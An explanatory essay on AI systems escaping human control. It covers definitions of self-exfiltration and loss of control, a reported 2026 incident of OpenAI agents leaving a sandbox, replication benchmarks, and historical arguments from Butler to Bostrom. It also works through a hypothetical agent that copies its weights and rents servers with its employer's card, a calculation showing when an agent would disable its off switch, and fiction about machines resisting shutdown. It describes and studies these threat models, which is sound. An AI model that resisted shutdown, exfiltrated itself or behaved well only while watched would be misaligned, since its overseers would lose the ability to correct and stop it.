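# AI escaping human control: the idea in fiction, in early arguments and in the evidence since

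## What it means for an AI to escape its controllers

An artificial intelligence (AI) system escapes its controllers when it leaves the bounds they set. It can do this by copying itself to computers elsewhere, by acting outside what its developer or user permitted, or by becoming impossible to stop. Because "escape" can mean any of these, people who disagree about whether an AI could escape sometimes have different events in mind. Novels and films have made the idea familiar, computer scientists have argued about it for decades, and researchers now test for it in laboratories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

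### Models, weights, agents and sandboxes

Most of the AI systems in the news run on a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes in numbers, combines them and passes the result to the next layer. Every connection between two units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a model. No programmer writes out its behaviour line by line, and its developers cannot fully predict what it will do.

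Once training ends, a model's weights are a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, but the file does nothing on its own. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Such an "open-weight" model has little left to escape from, because its developer has already given up control over where the copies go.

A model on its own turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. An agent is a model with tools (a web browser, a memory, a way to run code) and a task to do over many steps. Software around the model carries out the action the model's output calls for, feeds the result back in, and repeats. The Indian Express notes in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* that an agent can open email or write software with limited human intervention, so its errors can have effects well beyond a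 single conversation.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, for instance by cutting off internet access or limiting which files the program can change. It may not work, because a sandbox is itself software and can have faults, and because engineers often leave a small opening for something the program needs from outside. In the OpenAI test of July 2026, the agents could reach only an internal store of software packages, as The Indian Express reported in *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026).

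Researchers also use terms such as "goals" and "deception" for AI systems. Bengio and colleagues define such terms by a system's outputs and their effects, leaving open whether the system is conscious or experiences anything. An AI system could escape in every sense below even if it had no conscious experience.

### Four things that people call escape

The clearest case of escape is an AI copying itself, because deleting the original leaves the copies in place. *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the term autonomous replication for an AI system that can make copies of itself which then spread online in the same way. Researchers distinguish two steps: self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems, and self-replication, in which it makes working copies on other machines. Definitions of self-replication vary in strictness.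 *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for language models, counts it only when the copy runs and the copying can continue across different computing environments.

A system can also act outside its permitted scope while it still runs on its developer's machines. For example, an AI assistant asked to find a free hour in the office calendar might make one by cancelling a colleague's meeting. The assistant is still running in the same place, and the user could close it at once. For such cases, The Indian Express draws a distinction that safety researchers often use between a capability failure, in which the system is unable to do the task, and an alignment failure, in which it does the task in a way that conflicts with what people expected. The cancelled meeting is an alignment failure, and researchers call a system that tends to behave this way misaligned.

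An AI system has also escaped its controllers if nobody can stop it. A printer that keeps printing after its owner presses "cancel" is a small, harmless example. An AI system might become unstoppable by disabling the program that monitors it or by blocking the command that shuts it down. It need not hide or move to do this, and its operators may know exactly which building it runs in.

The last case is dependence. Suppose a shop runs its till, stock orders and payroll through one program. The owner can switch the program off any evening, but then the shop could not open the next morning. Bengio and colleagues call the large-scale version passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions. The novelist Samuel Butler worried about dependence on machines in the nineteenth century. This case is better described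 as loss of control than as escape, because the system crosses no boundary.

Each of these calls for a different remedy. Better security for the model's weights would prevent copying, but it would not help the colleague whose meeting disappeared. A reliable off switch would solve the problem with the printer, but it would not help the shopkeeper, who already has one.

Some critics object to the whole vocabulary. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words like "rogue" and "autonomous" draw investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. They warn that an investigation framed this way could help the company defend itself. They have a point, because people choose what an agent may access, how secure to make its sandbox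 and who watches the logs. But investigators also need to know what the agent did, since no manager chose its individual steps. "Escape" can describe that behaviour as long as the word is not taken to settle who is to blame.

### What an escape by copying needs

An AI system can escape by copying itself only if it has a reason to leave, a way out, and the means to keep running once outside, and if the attempt to recall it fails.

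An AI could have a reason to leave without wishing for freedom. Training can give a model a goal that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach the spot rather than collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training because both goals led to the same behavior. A model that acquired an unintended goal in this way would have a reason to leave if it could pursue that goal better somewhere else.

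In a hypothetical case, an AI developer uses its own agent to pay the company's bills and plans to replace it on Friday with a newer model. Training has left the agent with a strong tendency to keep payments going whatever the consequences, and the changeover would interrupt them. The agent can reach the server that holds its weights, and it has an open internet connection. On Thursday night it sends the weights to a commercial data centre, rents machines there with the company's card and starts a copy of itself. The staff notice the charge on Monday, but by then the copy has moved to machines they cannot trace.

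Changing a single detail of this example could prevent the escape or cut it short. If training had left no such tendency, the agent would pay Thursday's bills and the staff would switch it off on Friday, without it ever using the open connection to escape. If the tendency were there but the connection carried only short text messages, the weights, which make a very large file, would not get through. If the file did get through but the data centre asked new customers for proof of identity, the agent would have none to give, and the weights would sit in storage with no copy of the agent running. This would still be a serious leak, because a person who found the file could run it. If everything went to plan until Monday, but the staff then phoned the data centre in time for it to shut down the machines and wipe the file, the agent would have escaped only temporarily.

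The need to meet all four conditions may be reassuring for a single escape attempt. If each condition held half the time, independently of the rest, one attempt in sixteen would succeed. Those odds are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because skill at finding software flaws helps an agent break out of a sandbox, find machines to run on and stay hidden from a search. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If the chance of success were one in a thousand per run, a thousand independent runs would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

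Researchers who test for escape by copying mostly test the practical steps. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from the AI Security Institute, separately tests the abilities involved in replication: obtaining money or computing power, getting weights out, installing them on new machines and persisting there for long periods. Of the four conditions, these tasks cover the way out and the means to keep running, and touch on resistance to recall. They do not test whether a model has any reason to leave. The institute's results also show that weakness at a single step can prevent replication. The five leading models in its original study could rent machines from cloud providers and extract weights from behind simple security, but they struggled with the identity checks that firms run on new customers and with setting up a copy that would last. The researchers concluded that those models posed no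 credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving fast.

The four conditions also help to sort the defences. The Indian Express describes two strands of safety research: one tries to make a system pursue the objectives its developers intended, and the other concentrates on external control and security. If the first succeeded, the system would have no reason to leave. The second tries to block the ways out and to make it possible to recall a system that has escaped, and is most useful if the first has failed.

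### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define control in their glossary as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. By that definition, loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whether or not it has moved to other computers. Definitions of loss of control differ mainly over how severe and how lasting the situation must be.

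Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly. In their main text, it means that nobody any longer has control over one or more general-purpose AI systems, and that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The wording in their glossary, "no clear path to regaining control", does not cover quite the same cases. Suppose an AI system ran a country's power grid and the only way to stop it was to black out the country for a month. That would meet the first wording, because the blackout would be extremely costly, but arguably not the second, because the way to regain control would be clear. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording of the main text and bases its whole scheme for responding to incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", since responders can still do something about the extremely costly cases. It adds that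 even the impossible cases would not always end in extinction or catastrophe.

Other bodies use looser definitions, which don't require the loss of control to last. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is concerned with humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), applies the term when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Whether loss of control has already happened therefore depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was referring to the OpenAI agents when he said in November 2026 that "significant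 loss of control events" were already occurring, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. Those events don't meet the stricter definition of Bengio and colleagues, because people did stop the agents.

So an AI system can escape without any loss of control in the strict sense. The bill-paying agent whose copy the data centre wiped on Monday is a hypothetical example, and the OpenAI agents are a real one.

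People can also lose control of AI without an escape, for example by depending on it heavily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gradual version, in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and another in which people release a highly capable agent on purpose. A developer who publishes a model's weights could leave the world in much the same position as an agent that smuggles them out, but a definition limited to break-outs would cover only the agent's case.

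According to Bengio and colleagues, the active kind of loss, in which the system itself undermines control, requires three factors. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control. It must have a propensity to use them harmfully, either because it is misaligned or because someone directs it to. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how important the surrounding systems are and what the AI system can reach and has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud computing may present very different risks even if they run on the same model.

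### What each kind of evidence can bear

Material about AI escape ranges from films to incident reports. Documented incidents are the strongest evidence on whether a real system could escape, followed by tests, then arguments, then stories. Surveys measure only what people believe about escape.

A story can show that an AI escape is conceivable, which is useful because engineers can only guard against what somebody has thought of. But a novelist can make all four conditions hold by writing that they do, so the reader learns nothing about how often they would hold together in reality.

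An argument shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. If a system can pursue nearly any goal more easily while switched on, and it pursues its goal by every available means, then it will resist being switched off. The conclusion is only as well supported as the premises, and a critic who doubts that real models pursue goals so single-mindedly can dispute the second one. One advantage of arguments over observation is that they can apply to systems that do not exist yet.

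A test shows that a system can do something under particular conditions, so the details of those conditions matter. Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights to new servers. The researchers who ran the study had given the model the opportunity and presented the weights to it as its own. The study shows that the model could take these steps, but not how a model would behave if nobody had arranged the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in a laboratory may not carry over to ordinary use.

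An incident that no experimenter planned shows that such an event can happen, but not how often. Some of its details, such as a badly sealed sandbox, may not recur. The UN panel's summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* treats the OpenAI case as a real-world warning of one possible route to loss of control. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it does not take the successful halt as proof that people will keep control of more capable agents.

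Experts range from those who find loss of control implausible to those who think it could lead to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The opinions of people who build and test these systems are useful because they may know things that have not been published. But the average of their survey answers mostly measures their guesses about those three questions, and it would shift if a new test or incident changed their minds.

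## Arguments that machines would slip from control, from Samuel Butler onwards

People argued that machines would slip from human control decades before anyone built an electronic computer. The early writers mostly explained how people might lose control of a machine, and later writers took up the question of why a machine would resist correction.

### Butler: people come to depend on machines

Samuel Butler was an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the Christchurch newspaper The Press on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. The letter applies the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler used the idea again in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has abolished its machines. In a later preface he recalled that the letter was the first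 part of the novel to be written.

Butler starts from the premise that machines improve far faster than animals or plants, and he illustrates it by comparing a lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day. He argues that people will keep improving machines because they profit from it, and that by choosing machines for their usefulness, people do for machinery what natural selection does for living things. He also says that more people every day spend their lives tending machines. He concludes that machines will one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

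In Butler's argument, people could lose control without any machine rebelling. He expects machines to treat people about as well as people treat their horses and dogs, because the machines would still need people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and says that anyone who objects that this is impossible proves that human servitude has already begun.

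The letter is partly a joke (it also discusses the courtship of steam engines), but it ends with a serious test of control, which is whether people could still stop using machines if they decided to. In the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, they could not. But depending on machines does not show that machines rule. A city cannot do without its water pipes, yet the council still decides where they run, because pipes make no decisions. Butler's conclusion requires machines that make decisions, and in 1863 these were only a forecast. He expected inventors to give machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect has done for people.

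In *Erewhon*, Butler gives the argument to a professor, whose book persuades his country to destroy all machinery introduced in the previous 271 years. An opponent of the professor argues that machines are extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has simply lengthened his forearm. The comparison is less convincing for a machine that can run unattended for weeks than for a spade, which does nothing once the digger lets go.

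### Turing: clever machines and the power switch

By 1951 a few electronic computers were running, and the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out much of the theory behind them, discussed on the radio whether they could think. In one talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), broadcast on the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society, he asked his audience to suppose that thinking machines were possible. He argued that such machines would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, and pointed to *Erewhon* for a picture of this.

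Turing did not explain how greater intelligence would give machines control. Intelligence alone does not guarantee it, since government ministers can dismiss scientists who are cleverer than they are. Turing mentioned *Erewhon*, so he may have had in mind Butler's answer, that people would come to depend on the machines, but he did not argue for it.

Another talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, gives more of the reasoning. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program and enough storage it can imitate any other calculating machine. If the brain is a machine whose behaviour one could in principle calculate, then a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. And a machine that can think might think better than people do. Turing acknowledged that nobody knew how to write such a program, that existing computers probably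 had too little storage, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes it impossible, even in theory, to predict the brain's behaviour.

Turing thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. If the danger came at all, he expected it within the next thousand years.

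In his talk, Turing mentioned the off switch only as a concession and did not say whether it would work. For that to work, somebody would have to recognise the strategic moment, the machine would have to leave the switch alone, and people would have to manage without the machine afterwards. Butler had already doubted that people could manage, and nine years after Turing's talk Norbert Wiener doubted that they would recognise the moment.

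### Wiener: speed, learning and literal orders

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, he attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. Turing had attacked it too, remarking that a gardener can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. Wiener thought the belief was dangerous because it led people to assume they could step in whenever they liked, and so to dismiss Butler's warning.

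A machine can get out of hand without being cleverer than its operators if it is faster than they are. To prevent an accident, the operators have to find out what the machine is doing, realise that it is going wrong, and act. If the machine finishes first, their power to stop it is useless. Wiener compares them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. An operator may have a working off switch, but "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

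This argument assumes the least of all the early ones, because it requires neither human-level intelligence nor a motive in the machine. In one real case, on 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $400 million. The obvious remedies are to slow the machine down, make it wait for approval, or have another fast machine monitor it. But the first two reduce the speed that people wanted the machine for.

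Wiener's example of learning is a checkers (draughts) program developed at IBM. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, with a fixed weight for each factor. The learning program stops from time to time, reviews the record of earlier games, and calculates which weights correspond best to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat their programmer. Wiener concluded that they therefore "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

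The argument is that a programmer who cannot foresee what a program will do does not fully control it. That is true of the checkers program, but "escape" is a strong word for a program that kept to the rules, affected only the board, and could have been switched off. Its programmer had enough control for a board game. Unpredictability matters more in a machine that acts quickly on the outside world, because people can then neither foresee the harm nor stop it in time.

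Wiener's remaining argument concerns machines that carry out orders literally. He retells "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The man got the money he asked for, but his wish left out nearly everything else he cared about. Machines could carry out orders in the same way. If the owner of a bottle factory programs a machine for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that has learned strategy from war games may win on points but destroy the nation, if the rules of the game don't match what the country wants.

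Wiener assumes that people seldom manage to state everything they want, that a machine pursues what they did state, and that it may be too fast to interrupt. He concludes that people had better be sure the purpose they give it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Training can go wrong in a similar way even if nobody words an order badly, as it did with the agent that ignored the moved coin.

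In a passage on slavery, Wiener comes close to saying that a machine might resist. He writes that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagines a clever Greek philosopher who belongs to a duller Roman and ends up running his master's affairs. But the philosopher has a life of his own to care about, and Wiener does not say what a machine would have instead.

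### Good: machines that design better machines

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supposed that somebody had spent perhaps $100 million building a machine good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

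He also expected the change to be abrupt. A mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size, so people would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

I. J. Good made the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine, which most writers now call a superintelligence, as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first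 such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

It follows almost directly from Good's definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. An intelligence explosion needs a further premise about how the improvements add up, which the definition doesn't settle and Good does little to support. If each machine designs a successor 50 percent more capable than itself, the newest machine after ten generations is about 58 times as capable as the first. But if improvements become harder to find, so that the gain halves each time, from 50 percent to 25, then 12.5, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 2.4 times as capable as the first.

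In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that there was none. He guessed then that the explosion would come in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Both predictions were too early, which suggests that he underestimated how hard it would be to build such a machine, but does not refute his argument about what would happen once one existed.

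The condition that the machine be docile matters most for control, because Good relies on the machine itself to explain how to control it. A machine that was not docile could give instructions that sounded right but did not work, and people, who by definition would be far less clever, might not notice. They would need some way to check that the machine was docile before they trusted its advice. Eric Drexler and Vernor Vinge later disagreed about whether people could safely confine it in the meantime.

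Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and remarked that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". All three references he gives for the intelligence explosion are to his own writings, which supports his observation. The broader worry about control had received more attention, and by then had appeared in a New Zealand newspaper, on BBC radio and in *Science*.

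Good's 1965 paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He reckoned it would be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

Good also wrote briefly about machines' motives. In one science fiction story he mentions, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good saw this as a minor difficulty, because the machine could gradually improve itself instead. In 1962 he argued that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, in reply to the claim that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. The example is useful because an engineer can predict a missile's course from its target without knowing whether it feels anything. But it does not explain why a machine with a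 harmless task would turn against the people in charge of it.

### Instrumental goals: why a machine might resist

The later explanation relies on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve another goal, as people want money for the things it buys. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous if its designers took no special precautions. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win while it is switched off, so it would resist shutdown. It would also try to break into other computers, copy itself and acquire resources, because these would help it play more and better chess.

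Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that a few instrumental goals would serve nearly all of them. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and has more resources.

The argument as applied to shutdown assumes that an agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its goal best, that staying on serves the goal better than being shut down, and that nothing in the goal counts against interfering with the switch. It follows that an agent that can easily interfere will do so.

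Suppose an agent has a task that yields 1 unit of value a day for 100 days, and there is a 50 percent chance that its operator will shut it down after day 10. The agent can leave the switch alone, or it can disable the switch at the start at a cost of 2 units. If it leaves the switch alone, it is certain of 10 units and has an even chance of the other 90:

10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55

If it disables the switch, it gets all 100 units less the cost:

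100 − 2 = 98

An agent that picks the larger number disables the switch, though neither sum includes a term for survival, fear or a wish for power. Shutdown does not have to be likely for this to happen. If *p* is the chance of shutdown and *c* is the number of units lost by disabling the switch, disabling it gives the larger sum whenever 90*p* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 2, a 3 percent chance of shutdown is enough.

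An agent needs a reason to leave if it is to escape by copying itself, and the same reasoning can give it one. If the agent could copy itself to another computer at a loss of 5 units, and the copy could finish the task there, copying would be worth 95.

The result depends on the assumption that only finished work counts. The agent treats the operator's decision to stop it as 90 lost units and gives it no other weight. With a different goal, the same agent in the same situation would leave the switch alone.

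| What the agent's goal counts | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work only | 55 | 98 |
| Finished work, less 50 units for disobedience | 55 | 48 |
| Finished work, plus credit for days lost to a shutdown | 100 | 98 |
| Benefit to an operator who stops only harmful work | 55 | 8 |

A penalty for disobedience reverses the choice if it exceeds 43 units, the gap between 98 and 55. Full credit for lost days also reverses it, because the agent then loses nothing by being shut down and would lose 2 units by preventing it.

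The helpful agent is different because it treats a shutdown as information. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that its last 90 days of work would do harm, at 1 unit a day, and the operator will stop it only in that case. If the agent disabled the switch, it would take an even chance of doing 90 units of good or 90 of harm, for an expected total of 10 + 45 − 45 − 2 = 8. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied the general form of this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* and found that an agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to leave the switch to that person, provided the person's choices are a good enough guide to what they want.

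So intelligence alone does not make an agent resist shutdown. But getting the goal right is harder than the table suggests. A penalty for touching the switch would not stop the agent from talking the operator out of pressing it, or from copying itself elsewhere. If the credit for lost days were worth more to the agent than its work, it would try to get itself shut down. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined such difficulties in *Corrigibility* and found no fully satisfactory solution. Developers would also have to train any penalty into the model, which may leave it with a slightly different goal from the one they intended.

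An agent might also leave the switch alone only because an attempt to disable it is too likely to fail. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, before the agent has done any work. The attempt is then worth 100*q* − 2, which exceeds 55 only if *q* is above 57 percent. An agent that counts only finished work would behave perfectly while the operator watched it closely, and would disable the switch once its chances improved. The operator could not tell from its good behaviour alone whether it valued obedience.

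### The objection that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, think that people who fear a machine takeover are confusing intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and treats the choice of end as a separate matter. He argues that humans have both intelligence and a taste for dominance because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, and that an AI system designed by engineers need not have a taste for dominance just because it is intelligent. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in *Scientific American*. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because evolution gave them one, and that AI systems have not evolved that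 way.

This is a good reply to Turing's remark that machines would take control, and to Wiener's comparison with a slave, because neither author explains where the machine's motive would come from. It is weaker against the argument from instrumental goals. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and uses this as a premise. The agent in the calculation disables the switch because it would finish less work if somebody turned it off, even though it has no instinct to survive and no interest in power. Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

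When LeCun and Russell argued about this online in 2019, LeCun answered that only incompetent engineers would give a powerful machine such a bare goal. He expected engineers to build safeguards into its objective, and to add more if it behaved badly in ways nobody had foreseen. LeCun therefore expects the calculation to include the penalty for disobedience. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can write a penalty that covers every way around the switch, and train a model to respect it. Developers could correct their mistakes as they went, as they do with cars and aircraft, but only as long as a faulty system did not prevent them.

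Pinker also rejects the idea that a machine could be both brilliant and literal-minded. He argues that a system clever enough to run the world's factories would realise that the owner of a bottle factory does not want unlimited bottles. It probably would, but it could correctly predict the owner's dismay and still go on making bottles if its only goal was to make as many as possible. Similarly, a lawyer trying to win a case may know exactly what the other side meant by a clause in a contract and still hold them to the wording.

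The critics have a stronger argument if they question whether real AI systems choose in the way the calculation assumes. Omohundro and Bostrom describe an agent that compares long-run outcomes and picks the best by a single fixed standard. A language model learns to predict text and is then trained further on tasks and on ratings of its answers, which may not produce anything so consistent. The less a model resembles that agent, the less the calculation can predict about it, which is one reason researchers now test models directly for resistance to shutdown. But the way language models are trained also weakens LeCun and Zador's argument. The models never had to compete for survival, but they learn from text by people whose ancestors did, and could pick up resistance to shutdown by imitation, without calculating anything.

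## Stories of machine minds that spread through networks

The best-known fictional machine that resists shutdown, HAL 9000 in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), never leaves its ship. HAL is the computer that runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. After it reports a fault that the crew cannot find, two astronauts shut themselves in a pod where it cannot hear them and agree to disconnect it if it turns out to be wrong. HAL reads their lips through the window. It treats their plan as a danger to the mission, kills one of them outside the ship, and cuts off life support to three hibernating crew members. The survivor, Dave Bowman, gets back in through an airlock, enters the room that holds HAL's memory, and pulls out the modules one by one while HAL pleads with him.

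HAL has a reason to resist being shut down but nowhere to escape to. Nobody in the film considers that it might send itself to Earth by radio, so Bowman only has to reach one room to disconnect it. If a machine runs across a network, there may be no single room where it can be shut down, or nobody may know where that room is.

### A faulty home computer

*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) described a machine that works through a network, 22 years before HAL. Murray Leinster was the pen name of the American writer Will F. Jenkins, and the story appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* when very few people had ever used a computer. In it, ordinary homes have a "logic", a set with a screen and keys. The logics connect to the "tank", a building that stores facts and recorded broadcasts and also connects their calls.

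A flaw too small for the factory's gauges to detect makes one logic, Joe, different from the rest. The family that owns Joe leaves it on when they go out one Sunday. By two in the afternoon, Joe has explored the tank, thrown some of its switches and disabled the circuits that block improper questions. Logics everywhere then offer to answer anything. One tells a man who asked only as a joke how to poison his wife without getting caught. Others tell a 14-year-old how to counterfeit money and give a drunk the recipe for a sobering drink that makes him rich. There are 54 more robberies than usual in 24 hours. The narrator, a repairman, insists that Joe "ain't vicious" and just wants to do its job properly.

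Joe gets out through the cable that every logic has. It stays in the family's flat and controls the tank remotely, so it never needs to be able to run anywhere else. When the father switches off the set on Sunday evening, the trouble stops everywhere, though nobody knows why. The children switch the set back on on Monday.

The repairman begs the technicians to shut down the tank. One of them replies that the tank has done the computing for every business for years, and that without logics people would return to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run". Butler had asked in 1863 whether people could still give up their machines, and in Leinster's story they can't. But anybody who can find Joe can stop it. The repairman realizes that only a logic could have arranged all this, so he asks a public logic where to find the one responsible. It gives him the address, because logics cannot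 lie. He replaces Joe with a spare and puts Joe in his cellar.

He doesn't destroy Joe, though. Joe could make him a couple of million dollars, or find out how an old man might stop being old. He admits that he sometimes thinks about turning Joe on, and only his restraint keeps it off.

The literary scholar H. Bruce Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, credits Leinster with accurately anticipating how computers would look and work in 1990s society. The Computer History Museum points out that the machinery is much more old-fashioned. Every logic depends on the tank, which runs on relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges. The Arpanet, the 1969 research network that grew into the internet, had no such central machine.

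### The telephone network and Colossus

In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone network becomes conscious, so there is no single machine to unplug. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* dates the story to January 1964, when *Playboy* published it, while History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* dates it to 1961. In the story, every telephone rings at once in 1975, soon after satellites have joined up the world's telephone systems. A group of engineers come to suspect that the network now has enough switches to act as a brain, and that the ringing was the cry of a newborn. History of Information quotes the journalist John Markoff, who describes the network behaving like a baby and causing chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. The engineers decide to shut down the satellites, but the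 satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground.

The four conditions fit this story awkwardly. The network has no reason to leave and needs no way out, because it comes into being outside anyone's control. It runs on equipment that telephone companies maintain for other purposes. People could recall it only by giving up long-distance calls, and by the time they think of that, the equipment no longer responds to them.

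In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the president of a future United States of North America deliberately gives a computer irreversible command of the country's nuclear weapons. The computer, Colossus, is sealed inside the Rocky Mountains. The president reasons that a machine that has no emotions and that nobody can break into will be safer than a politician, but Colossus's designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts.

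Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, called Guardian, and asks for a communication line to it. Guardian makes the same request, and both governments agree. The machines begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories that no human has thought of, too fast for the scientists on either side to follow. Alarmed, the two leaders cut the line. Each machine then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the line is restored. The leaders give in, and the machines destroy the missiles in flight, but the explosions kill thousands of people.

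Forbin and his Soviet colleague Kupri then plan to disable the warheads a few at a time, during routine maintenance. The machines have Kupri killed. Colossus detects the sabotage, sets off one of the warheads they tampered with in its silo, and has a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles as punishment. At the end, Colossus tells Forbin that people will come to love it.

Colossus pursues the goal its makers gave it, preventing war, as literally as Wiener had feared a machine might. The governments themselves build its means of escape. It needs no copy elsewhere because the mountain protects it, and any attempt to regain control leads to the destruction of a city. The link to Guardian removes the last outside force that might have helped. Each country's missiles had threatened the other's machine, but once linked, the machines control both arsenals. The novel therefore meets even the strict definition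 of loss of control, although Colossus never moves. By the last chapter Colossus rules the world, though the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists it among "huge computers with delusions of grandeur".

### The escape in *The Adolescence of P-1*

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) follows a program that escapes by copying itself, from its creation to the army's attempt to destroy it. John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) had already featured a program that travels through a network, but as a tool rather than a character.

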